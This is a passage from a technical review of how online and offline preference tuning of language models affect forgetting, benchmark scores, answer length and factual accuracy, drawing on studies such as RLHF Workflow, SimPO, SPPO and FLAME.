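One possible explanation for the difference is the direction of KL divergence that each method minimises. SFT averages over the target's answers, so it penalises the model for giving low probability to any answer in the data, and the model may take probability from old behaviour to cover those answers. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers and can shift the new behaviour while leaving the old in place. In a simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and one for the new task, the model lost 0.12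 of its overlap with the old curve under the SFT-like objective and almost none under the reinforcement-learning objective. The result depends on the set-up. When the simulated model had only a single curve, it forgot slightly less under the SFT-like objective (0.64 against 0.70), and when the new task lay far enough away, the model also forgot under the reinforcement-learning objective.

The evidence for the proposed KL law is weaker than the evidence for the basic finding. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, and in some cases the method with greater divergence forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with six data points in each test. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*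 (2026), SFT and an on-policy method with the same teacher changed a model's outputs by almost the same amount, but SFT retained 83% of earlier performance and the on-policy method retained 95%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for the cause of forgetting inside the network, and reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the components behind older skills but learned the new task more slowly.

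Other replies question how much of the gap is due to SFT itself. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen model for SFT and found much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model's own style was presumably closer to the teacher's. After SFT, it even beat the reinforcement-learning models on one difficult science test. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simple theoretical model that SFT on new data alone drives old behaviour to zero, but mixing in a fraction of old examples preserves it in the same proportion. In that analysis, the reinforcement-learning target already includes the old behaviour, so the comparison depends on the chosen targets as well as the methods, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out.

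The strongest challenge comes from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain: SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think* (2026), which argues that researchers should choose each method's settings for retention as well as for new skill. It cites evidence that a smaller learning rate can reduce the damage from SFT with little loss of new skill. Chen and colleagues had tried a smaller rate and found that SFT then learned the task less well. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried five rates and still found a gap between SFT and reinforcement learning. The size of reinforcement learning's advantage is therefore in dispute. Models also forget during reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) follows individual problems that a model learns to solve and then forgets during GRPO, and finds that replaying earlier successful answers helps preserve the range of problems it can solve.

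Nearly all of this evidence comes from training that rewards correct answers, and most of it compares reinforcement learning with SFT, not with DPO. If the same argument holds for helpfulness, online tuning should leave truthfulness, calibration and hedging closer to the starting model wherever they don't affect the reward. Offline tuning on another author's answers should pull the model toward that author's habits, which could be an improvement if the author was more careful. Online tuning will still remove behavior that the reward model penalizes, including hedging if hedged answers consistently score lower.

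## How do benchmark scores change under each kind of tuning?

Benchmark scores provide little evidence that online tuning protects a skill such as mathematics better than offline tuning does, even though training a model on its own answers seems to reduce forgetting. In the closest comparison, two models tuned from the same starting model, one with online DPO and the other with offline DPO, scored within 1.4 points of each other on all six tests of skill and knowledge. In other experiments, a change of loss, learning rate or reward model often moved the scores by much more.

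### One starting model, tuned both ways

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied SFT to Llama-3-8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, using public instruction datasets. They then tuned the resulting model in two ways.

The offline version used DPO for one pass over Nectar, a public preference dataset. Models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B-chat generated the answers in Nectar, and GPT-4 ranked them.

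The online version used three rounds of iterative DPO, each with 20,000 new prompts. The current model generated a batch of answers to every prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The reward model was trained on ten public preference datasets, some covering mathematics or code. The SFT model was the reference in every round, so the reward's effect didn't compound across rounds.

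The two versions differ in who wrote the answers, but also in the prompts, the judge and the number of passes over the data, so even a clear gap between them wouldn't isolate the effect of online sampling.

Iterative DPO raised chat scores much more than offline DPO did. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a strong reference model, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The starting model had a win rate of 10.2%, which rose to 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after iterative DPO.

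Offline and iterative DPO scored about the same on the other tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the score rose from 74.2% to 79.8% with offline DPO and 80.7% with iterative DPO. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it went from 64.7% to 64.5% with offline DPO and 65.3% with iterative DPO. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, it fell from 65.2% to 63.4% with offline DPO and 64.6% with iterative DPO. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so those scores correspond to 107, 104 and 106 working programs.

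Offline and iterative DPO both raised TruthfulQA scores by at least 7 points in one paper, but the paper doesn't reliably show which raised them more, because two of its tables conflict. The score rose from 53.4% to 61.8% with offline DPO. One table lists iterative DPO at 60.4%, which is 1.4 points behind offline. The other lists what appears to be the same iterative model, with every other score identical, at 62.2%, which is 0.4 points ahead, and gives 60.4% for a variant trained to write shorter answers. The two numbers are probably swapped in one of the tables.

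Dong and colleagues repeated the iterative training with two other rewards. One subtracted a penalty for length, which shortened the average answer by 42% on a set of hard chat prompts. The other came from UltraRM-13B, an older reward model that is worse at recognising good reasoning and has a stronger bias towards long answers. Across the three online runs, GSM8K ranged from 78.8% to 80.7% and HumanEval from 63.7% to 66.5%. The 2.8-point range on HumanEval is more than twice the gap between the offline and online versions. Dong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM gives higher scores to heavily commented code, which looks helpful but doesn't make the program more correct.

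### Three more studies, and a table of changes

*LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and Llama-3-8B with SFT, then offline DPO on a large mixture of public preference data, and then one online round. For the online round, the model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and PairRM, a small preference model, picked the best and worst. Because this round started from the offline-tuned model, its scores show the effect of adding online tuning to offline tuning, but not the effect of using online tuning instead.

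Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared their own offline loss with DPO and seven other methods. They used two kinds of set-up, which they call Base and Instruct:

- In the Base settings, they did the SFT themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback's existing answers, which other models had written.
- In the Instruct settings, they took a released chat model, had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and let PairRM choose the pair.

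The Instruct settings used answers the model generated itself, but it wrote all of them in a single pass before training, so the tuning was still offline. The Base and Instruct settings also differ in more than the source of the answers, because the released chat models had already gone through extensive tuning that their developers haven't fully disclosed.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) ran both PPO and DPO from the same SFT versions of the original Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, an open research model. The preference data came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), in which people compared answers from an early Anthropic model.

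The table shows changes in percentage points from the model before preference tuning. In the rows for Yu and colleagues, "then one online round" means the total change after both stages. A dash means no score.

| Study and starting model | Tuning | Who wrote the answers | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval | Same start tuned both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Offline DPO | Other models | +8.4 | +5.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 | Yes |
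| Same | Iterative DPO, three rounds | The model itself | +7.0 (or +8.8) | +6.5 | +0.6 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma-2B | Offline DPO | Mostly other models | +1.3 | −1.6 | +0.3 | – | In sequence only |
| Same | Then one online round | The model itself | +1.9 | +0.2 | +0.5 | – | In sequence only |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Offline DPO | Mostly other models | +5.8 | +3.9 | −0.5 | – | In sequence only |
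| Same | Then one online round | The model itself | +6.9 | +3.2 | −0.6 | – | In sequence only |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-Base | Offline DPO | Other models | +12.7 | −6.4 | −1.6 | – | No |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Base | Offline DPO | Other models | +8.2 | −7.7 | −0.6 | – | No |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-Instruct | Offline DPO | The model itself | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | – | No |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Instruct | Offline DPO | The model itself | +7.4 | −18.9 | −0.2 | – | No |
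| Li and colleagues, Pythia and Llama-7B | PPO, and separately DPO | PPO: the model itself; DPO: another model | Down about 25% from the pretrained model, averaged over both | – | – | – | Yes |

Test set-ups differ between studies, so only score changes within a study are worth comparing. For example, Meta's chat version of Llama-3-8B scores 43.9% on TruthfulQA in the first study and 51.7% in Meng and colleagues' study.

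### Why TruthfulQA usually goes up

All six rows for models in the Llama-3-8B family show TruthfulQA gains of 5.8 to 8.4 points (or up to 8.8, if the higher score is right). These rows cover tuning on other models' answers and on the model's own, with both fixed and refreshed data. The model family predicts the gain fairly well, and knowing whether the tuning was online adds little.

Meng and colleagues call it surprising that a reward for helpfulness raises scores on a test of truthfulness, and guess that the preference data contain examples that emphasise truthfulness. There is good reason to believe this, because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which rated each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A reward learned from those labels therefore reflects GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness as well as helpfulness.

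Scores may also have risen because UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. Dong and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts in their online rounds, and Nectar also draws on UltraFeedback. The other two studies with rising scores used UltraFeedback directly. Unless the developers used versions of the data without those questions, their models were trained on some of the test questions, with GPT-4 or a reward model scoring the answers. This could have raised the scores of both the offline and online versions, which would explain why they rose by similar amounts. It also makes the rise weaker evidence that the models became more truthful in general.

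The test format also limits the result. Meng et al. and Yu et al. used a public leaderboard's multiple-choice version, so a model could improve its score and still invent facts when writing its own answers.

Mistral-Instruct is the only model in the three studies that did not improve. It started at 66.8%, higher than any other starting model in the table scored after tuning. Perhaps its developers had already obtained whatever gain this kind of data can give.

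### Why one study found a fall

Li and colleagues report that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average across four models and both algorithms. This is almost certainly a relative change, because they also describe a drop in the error rate on a separate ethics test from 56.8% to about 39% as a 31% improvement, which is correct only in relative terms. A relative fall of 25% would take a model from 40% accuracy to 30%, for example.

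These changes are also measured from the pretrained model, before SFT, and SFT caused most of the fall in truthfulness. Both PPO (online) and DPO (offline) started with that loss, and PPO did not reverse it. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of SFT than about the choice between online and offline tuning.

But SFT can also raise TruthfulQA scores. In Yu and colleagues' models, the score rose from 33.1% to 43.8% for Gemma-2B and from 43.9% to 54.3% for Llama-3-8B. The obvious difference between the two studies is the example answers. Yu and colleagues used 1.84 million examples, a large share of them from GPT-4, while Li and colleagues used about 100,000 preferred answers from the HH data. An early model wrote those answers, and people had preferred each one to a single alternative, so it could still be false.

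The HH comparisons are probably less to blame than the HH answers. They were the largest part of the offline mixture in Yu and colleagues' first experiments, at 38%, and the final models trained on the same mixture plus three more datasets. Their TruthfulQA scores still rose. Unlike DPO, SFT teaches the model to reproduce the better answer outright, mistakes included. (It is also possible that the rest of the mixture simply outweighed the HH pairs.)

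Li and colleagues used influence functions to try to trace the damage to individual training examples. These functions estimate how the model's loss on a test example would change if one training example were given more weight. For the largest Pythia model, the estimates suggest that a small number of SFT examples caused most of the damage to truthfulness. If so, removing those examples might prevent most of it, but Li and colleagues didn't retrain the models without them to check.

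Their test could also account for some of the fall. They showed the model four or five options and asked it to repeat the correct one, so a model has to follow the instruction as well as know the answer. The pretrained models repeated one of the options 92% to 100% of the time. In one example from the paper, though, the reply gives the number of the first option with the wording of the second. Tuning on chatty answers could plausibly make such replies more common.

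At least three things could explain the difference in sign: the SFT answers, the preference data (which had no GPT-4 ratings for truthfulness and no TruthfulQA questions) and the test format. The SFT answers seem the most likely explanation, because Li and colleagues saw most of the drop during SFT. Online sampling is an unlikely explanation, since the score ended lower with both PPO and DPO.

### Mathematics depends on almost everything else

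GSM8K has the widest spread in the table, from a gain of 6.5 points to a loss of 18.9. The largest loss was for Llama-3-Instruct, which trained on its own answers and fell from 68.7% to 49.8%. Llama-3-Base, which trained on other models' answers, fell less, from 46.3% to 38.7%. The forgetting results would suggest the opposite pattern, though Llama-3-Instruct also started with a higher score and so had more room to fall.

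Self-generated answers don't cause the loss by themselves either. With the same recipe, Mistral-Instruct lost 0.2 points. Meng and colleagues later tuned Gemma-2-9B, a larger Google chat model, on its own answers, using a stronger reward model named ArmoRM to choose the pairs. With DPO, its score on a different version of the GSM8K test rose from 87.4% to 88.5%. They think the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models differ in some underlying way, but don't identify the cause.

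The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, had a dramatic effect. After users complained that the released Llama-3 models had become worse at mathematics, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct again at several rates. This experiment used their own loss, SimPO, which has no KL penalty:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
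| Before tuning | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.000001 (the released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

At half the released model's learning rate, the model kept two thirds of the gain in chat and lost 1.5 points on GSM8K instead of 21.1. The last row alone therefore doesn't show that preference tuning in general destroys mathematical ability. GSM8K scores are higher here than in the main table because the test set-up was different. For Gemma-2-9B, varying the learning rate over a similar range made almost no difference.

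The choice of loss affects scores just as much. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base on the same fixed UltraFeedback pairs with nine offline methods. Its GSM8K score started at 28.1% and ended between 4.8% and 42.2%, depending on the method. DPO lowered it to 21.8%. ORPO, which combines a preference loss with an SFT loss on the preferred answer, produced the highest score.

They suggest that this SFT term protects mathematics scores, which fits the earlier account of where DPO's lost probability goes. A right and a wrong solution in mathematics can overlap in all but one token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". An SFT term counteracts the loss by directly raising the probability of the preferred solution.

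A direct test supports the idea. When they added an SFT term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, the GSM8K score after tuning was 64.1% instead of 55.7%, compared with 68.7% before tuning. But the AlpacaEval win rate was 41.4% instead of 53.7%, and the TruthfulQA score was 60.5% instead of 63.9%. They list other possible causes for the losses in mathematics, including the training data and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing.

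Changing the reward model can raise or lower the TruthfulQA score, depending on the loss function. With DPO on Llama-3-Instruct, replacing PairRM with ArmoRM reduced the TruthfulQA gain from 7.4 to 4.7 points, but it also reduced the GSM8K drop from 18.9 to 14.2. With SimPO, the same replacement increased the TruthfulQA gain from 9.0 to 12.2.

GSM8K may have risen in the other two studies' Llama-3-8B models because both studies had put large mathematics datasets into SFT. Their starting models scored 74% and 77%, against 46% for Llama-3-Base after SFT on general conversations. Dong and colleagues also included reasoning problems among the online prompts and used a reward model with some mathematical training, but this can't fully explain the rise, because their offline version gained nearly as much. Preference tuning may be less likely to lower the score of a model that has already practised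 mathematics heavily, but Llama-3-Instruct started at 69% and lost the most. I don't think any single explanation in these studies fits every row.

### Knowledge hardly moves

MMLU changed by no more than 1.6 points in any DPO row. Yu and colleagues suggest that online tuning has little effect because the model writes both answers in each pair, so the pair is unlikely to contain knowledge the model lacks.

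One small experiment first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on 10,000 offline pairs, then added 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 online pairs. The average over six leaderboard tests, which include MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, stayed at 55.3% every time, while the win rate on a set of hard chat prompts rose from 12.7% to 14.6%. Using 100,000 offline pairs instead gave 56.0% on the leaderboard and 14.9% on chat. Online pairs were therefore much more efficient for improving chat but did not change the leaderboard average, though scores on individual tests may have moved in opposite directions.

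In their final models, with 60,000 online pairs, the online round raised that average by 0.6 points for Gemma-2B and 0.1 for Llama-3-8B. It moved their GSM8K scores in opposite directions. Gemma-2B regained the 1.6 points it had lost under offline DPO, while Llama-3-8B lost 0.7 of the 3.9 points it had gained.

Preference tuning may still help a model use knowledge it already has. Dong and colleagues' iterative model gained 6.5 points in mathematics from tuning on its own answers. Because the tuning data were tiny compared with the data for pretraining and SFT, they believe those earlier stages had already supplied the ability and preference tuning helped the model use it. A model that solves a problem on only some attempts can become more reliable if the reward model tends to score the correct attempts higher.

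The big changes in skill come from SFT. In Yu and colleagues' pipeline, it raised Gemma-2B's score on GSM8K from 16.9% to 53.4% and Llama-3-8B's from 51.6% to 76.7%. Some of the gain came from training on problems similar to the test's, because the SFT data included rewritten problems in the style of GSM8K. A difference of one or two points between online and offline DPO is minor by comparison.

Evidence on code is thinner because only Dong and colleagues tested it. Besides HumanEval, they used MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, where scores fell from 62.3% to 60.3% with offline DPO and 60.8% with iterative DPO. Scores also fell slightly on HumanEval with both methods, and again less with iterative DPO. The version with the length penalty, also online, ended slightly above the starting model on both tests, at 66.5% on HumanEval and 62.4% on MBPP. This suggests that the small losses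 came more from rewarding long answers than from preference tuning itself.

### What happens over several rounds

If online tuning works because the answers are fresh, each new round should help. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested several methods over three rounds, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same model as in the Mistral-Instruct setting above. They split about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and used one per round. In each round, the model wrote five answers to every prompt, and PairRM chose the best and worst.

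Their own method, SPPO, differs from iterative DPO in its loss. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the values of $h_\theta$ for the preferred and rejected answers, which measure how much more probable each has become than under the reference model. For a single pair with a clear winner, the two losses are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(h_w-h_l),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\big(h_w-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(h_l+\tfrac12\big)^2$$

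DPO looks only at the gap. Suppose training produces $h_w=0.5$ and $h_l=-0.5$, so that the good answer has become more likely and the bad one less likely. The DPO loss is 0.313 and the SPPO loss is zero. Now suppose it produces $h_w=-1$ and $h_l=-2$, so that both have become less likely. The gap is still 1, so the DPO loss is still 0.313, but the SPPO loss is 4.5. SPPO therefore penalises the drift toward unrated answers that DPO permits. (In practice, SPPO replaces the fixed targets with ones based on how often each answer beats the model's other answers.)

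These are the AlpacaEval 2 results. The win rates are length-controlled except in the last row, and the last column gives the average answer length in characters.

| Model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, iterative DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 1,723 to 2,189 |
| Mistral-7B, iterative IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 1,693 to 2,760 |
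| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 1,855 to 2,163 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% | 1,962 to 2,066 |
| Llama 2 70B, Self-Rewarding (raw win rate) | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | 1,092 to 2,552 |

Most of the benefit comes in the first round. Iterative DPO gained 6.7 points in the first round and 0.4 in the second, then lost 1.9 in the third. That drop might be due to chance, since the standard error of such a win rate is a little over one point. Iterative IPO peaked after the first round and fell in the next two. SPPO was still improving after three rounds with both models. Its gains shrank each round for Mistral-7B but held steady from the second round to the third for Llama-3-8B.

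Wu and colleagues chose the settings for iterative DPO and IPO by their win rate according to PairRM, whereas GPT-4 judged the results in the table. Over-optimisation is a plausible explanation when a model is trained on one judge's preferences and then scores worse with another. Wu and colleagues also report that iterative DPO and IPO tend to get worse on other benchmarks as their PairRM scores rise, and that SPPO doesn't. This is consistent with the difference in the loss, but one base model and one small judge are limited evidence for a general rule.

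Longer answers may account for some of these gains. In the second round of iterative IPO, the raw win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 23.8% to 21.1%. The answers had become 57% longer. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model judged its own answers for iterative DPO. Its raw win rate doubled over the three rounds, but its answers also became 2.3 times as long. Without a length-controlled score, it is unclear how much of the increase was real improvement.

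Comparing two of the studies gives a rough test of whether refreshing the answers matters. Meng and colleagues' DPO run on Mistral-Instruct and Wu and colleagues' iterative run used the same starting model, prompt source, number of answers per prompt (five) and judge (PairRM), but Meng and colleagues collected all the answers at once. Their model reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.8%, while the iterative run reached 24.2% at best. Another developer's three-round version, Snorkel, reached 26.4%, with much longer answers.

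For this model, generating new answers in each round brought no visible advantage over training on a single batch of the model's own answers. The comparison isn't clean, because the sampling temperature and the search for good settings differed. But it suggests that some of iterative DPO's large chat advantage in *RLHF Workflow* came from training on the model's own answers rather than from refreshing them. That agrees with Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that a fixed dataset works better when it includes the starting model's answers. The single-batch model also made a large gain in chat while its TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MMLU scores all stayed within 0.2 points of where they began.

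Tuning further for higher chat scores can still lower scores on academic benchmarks. Dong and colleagues mention that they could reach a win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 31.3% for the model they presented, but that academic benchmark performance then dropped significantly. They chose the lower-scoring model after people had looked at its answers to a random sample of prompts. Published scores for online tuning therefore depend partly on when the developers decided to stop.

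## Do answers contain more false claims after tuning for helpfulness?

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model invents facts in long answers, which multiple-choice tests can't show, by counting the claims one by one. After Llama 2 70B was tuned for helpfulness, its answers contained more false claims on all three test sets. The share of claims that were false rose for biographies but fell on the other two sets.

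These experiments used offline DPO on answers the model had written itself, with no online version for comparison. They show how a helpfulness reward can affect a model trained on its own answers, but not how the results would change if the model generated new answers during training.

### More claims, both right and wrong

The model first went through SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public crowdsourced dataset. It also learned to grade answers from 1,630 graded examples. It then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new instructions and graded them from 1 to 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest- and lowest-graded answers to each instruction formed a preference pair, and no step in the procedure checked facts.

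GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to the SFT model's 72.9% of the time. The table compares the two models' factual accuracy on 183 biographies, 241 fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaEval ("Alpaca Fact") and 141 other knowledge-heavy instructions ("FAVA"). Claim counts are averages per answer, and a claim counts as "false" if the checker found no support for it. The false share is the proportion of all claims in a test set that were false.

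| Test set | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims | False share | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7% → 42.3% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 56% → 59% | +22% |
| Alpaca Fact | 38.6% → 41.6% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 63% → 60% | +64% |
| FAVA | 54.4% → 52.9% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 55% → 49% | +69% |

On biographies, the tuned model made 11.7 more claims per answer, but only 3.5 more correct ones. The net addition was therefore about 30% correct, compared with 44% of claims before tuning, so the score fell. On Alpaca Fact, the model made 11.8 more claims per answer, and the net addition was 53% correct, compared with 37% of claims before tuning. The score rose, even though the model also made 5.6 more false claims per answer.

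The share of claims that are true rises whenever the added claims are more accurate than the old ones, but the number of false claims rises if even one added claim is false. The share matters to someone looking up a single fact in the answer, while the number matters to someone pasting the whole biography into a document.

The FAVA results are odd because FActScore got worse while the pooled share of false claims fell. FActScore averages over answers, so an answer with five claims has as much weight as one with fifty. Before tuning, shorter answers were evidently more accurate, so the average looked better than the pooled share.

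Preference tuning wasn't the largest source of errors on biographies. The pretrained model, prompted with five example biographies, made 13.5 false claims per answer. SFT took that to 26.8, and DPO added another 8.2. (The example biographies probably also kept the pretrained model's answers short, so the comparison isn't quite fair to SFT.)

Lin and colleagues repeated the helpfulness tuning, starting from a second SFT model (described below) that made fewer errors than the first. False claims per biography rose from 19.5 to 28.7, an increase similar to the earlier one. They rose only from 27.7 to 28.8 on Alpaca Fact and fell slightly on FAVA, from 22.4 to 22.0. The increase for biographies therefore seems reliable, but the increase on the other two test sets depends on the starting model.

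Lin and colleagues stopped after one round of tuning. More rounds might well increase false claims, because the procedure follows Self-Rewarding Language Models, where answers kept getting longer.

### How much of this is length?

On biographies, roughly four fifths of the additional false claims came from the tuned model making more claims, and one fifth from it being less accurate. The tuned model made 59.6 claims per biography, of which 35.0 were false. At its accuracy before tuning, about 33.3 of them would have been false.

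Longer answers can also contain a higher proportion of false claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies, varying only the requested length. At 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the words, the longer biography contains almost nine times as many errors. Accuracy fell less for descriptions of things other than people, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

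They tested three possible causes:

- An early mistake might lead to later ones. They altered the first sentence to make it false and let the model continue. The remaining sentences were 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left alone.
- A long text might be harder to keep accurate whatever it is about. They had the model write 100 to 400 words on a person's early life and then 200 words on the person's career. The accuracy of the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%.
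- The model might run out of things it knows. Writing 400 words on one part of a life gave lower accuracy than writing 200 words on each of two parts, by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

Only the third had a substantial effect. It would also explain why the cost of length varies so much. GPT-4o knew enough to get about nine in ten of its additional claims right, while Llama 2 70B, writing about people it often knew little about, got three in ten. (Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no more hallucination in longer descriptions, so the effect may not be universal.)

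Preference tuning often makes answers longer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Tülu 3 8B, an open model with published checkpoints, through each stage of training. The model's answers became 2.4 times as long between SFT and DPO, and the paper reports that DPO also amplified confident errors.

But a model can write at length without making as many false claims. Lin and colleagues also made preference pairs by checking facts. For fact-seeking instructions only, a program split each of the model's four answers into claims, compared them with Wikipedia passages, and paired the most accurate answer with the least accurate. Here are the biography results for each combination:

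| SFT answers | Preference pairs | FActScore | Correct / false claims | Win rate against the standard tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Human | Helpfulness (standard) | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Human | Factuality | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Human | Both | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Human and self-written | None | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 29.1% |
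| Human and self-written | Helpfulness | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 50.4% |
| Human and self-written | Both (full FLAME) | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

In the second and third rows, the same model wrote the answers in every pair. The instructions and the number of pairs differ, but the obvious reason for the 4.8-point gap is how the answers were ranked. On Alpaca Fact, adding factuality pairs to the helpfulness pairs cut false claims by 17%, while answers became only 4% shorter and the number of correct claims stayed about the same. So length accounts for much of the loss in factual accuracy, but the reward also affects which claims the model makes at a given length.

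The last three rows start from a model whose SFT data paired fact-seeking instructions with the pretrained model's answers and all other instructions with human answers. Even in the full FLAME recipe, DPO raised false claims per biography from 19.5 to 28.5. The recipe does better than standard tuning on biographies largely because its SFT stage did less harm.

The fact checker wasn't very precise, either. Its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with a human ranking. Developers can also use a truth-based reward in online tuning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses one that combines accuracy, detail and relevance.

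### Training on facts the model doesn't know

The idea that a model's own answers are safer for SFT than good human ones came from a pilot with Llama 2 7B, done only on biographies. Lin and colleagues gave the pretrained model retrieved Wikipedia passages while it wrote, which made its biographies much more accurate. They then trained the same model on those biographies to write without the passages.

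| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on answers written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers written with passages to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

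The better training answers produced the worse model. With SFT the difference was small, but with DPO it was 18 points.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the retrieved passages, which contained facts that were new to the model. Suppose a training biography gives the birthplace and birth year of an obscure actor. The model has no stored knowledge from which to predict them, so the training can't easily teach it to recall such facts in general. But it can learn that a biography of an obscure actor should include a specific place and year. When later asked about another obscure actor, it supplies a place and year that are probably wrong.

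This probably isn't the whole explanation for the DPO result. The two DPO runs differ in how the pairs were ranked as well as in where the preferred answers came from. The worst model also made 47.6 claims per biography, while the pretrained model made 34 to 36 with or without passages, so it wasn't just copying the length of its training answers. DPO rewards whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. That may have included a more detailed, document-like style, which the model then exaggerated. The drift of probability toward unrated answers, described earlier, could also have contributed.

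Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the basic mechanism more directly. Their hypothesis is that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, so it learns the best single guess for all of them. They trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D, where half of the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C. On new questions, the model favoured the correct letter when the question was familiar, but its answers shifted toward B and C as the questions became less familiar. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were instead spread evenly over the four letters, the model's guesses on unfamiliar new questions were also spread evenly.

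The same thing happened with trivia questions. A model trained on true answers to unfamiliar questions made up answers to new unfamiliar questions, while one trained to reply "I don't know" gave that reply to the new questions too. By this account, a detailed and correct answer can be bad training data if the model being trained couldn't have written it.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) dispute the mechanism in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, arguing that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They first confirmed that training on new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew. A small Qwen model trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts lost about 15 points of accuracy on other facts it had known, while one trained only on known facts lost almost nothing.

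They then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. Names that mixed realistic parts with code had an effect in between. If the model were learning a general habit of guessing, all of these names should have done the same harm.

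This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out the guessing habit. A model could learn to guess about strings that look like codes without guessing about real cities. Kaplan and colleagues also counted only questions the model had answered correctly before training, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly studied questions it could never answer. Interference and guessing could both add false claims to the same biography.

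The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is guessing, developers should remove unfamiliar facts from the training data or teach the model to leave them out of its answers. If it is interference, the model can learn new facts safely as long as its outputs stay close to what they were. Kaplan and colleagues cut their 15-point loss to about 2 points by penalizing the model for departing from an earlier snapshot's predictions, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This penalty is similar to the KL penalty in preference tuning, but they tested it only with SFT and short answers.

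### Are a model's own answers enough?

Training on the model's own answers, as online tuning always does, should help if unfamiliar facts are the problem, but two later studies suggest that it isn't enough.

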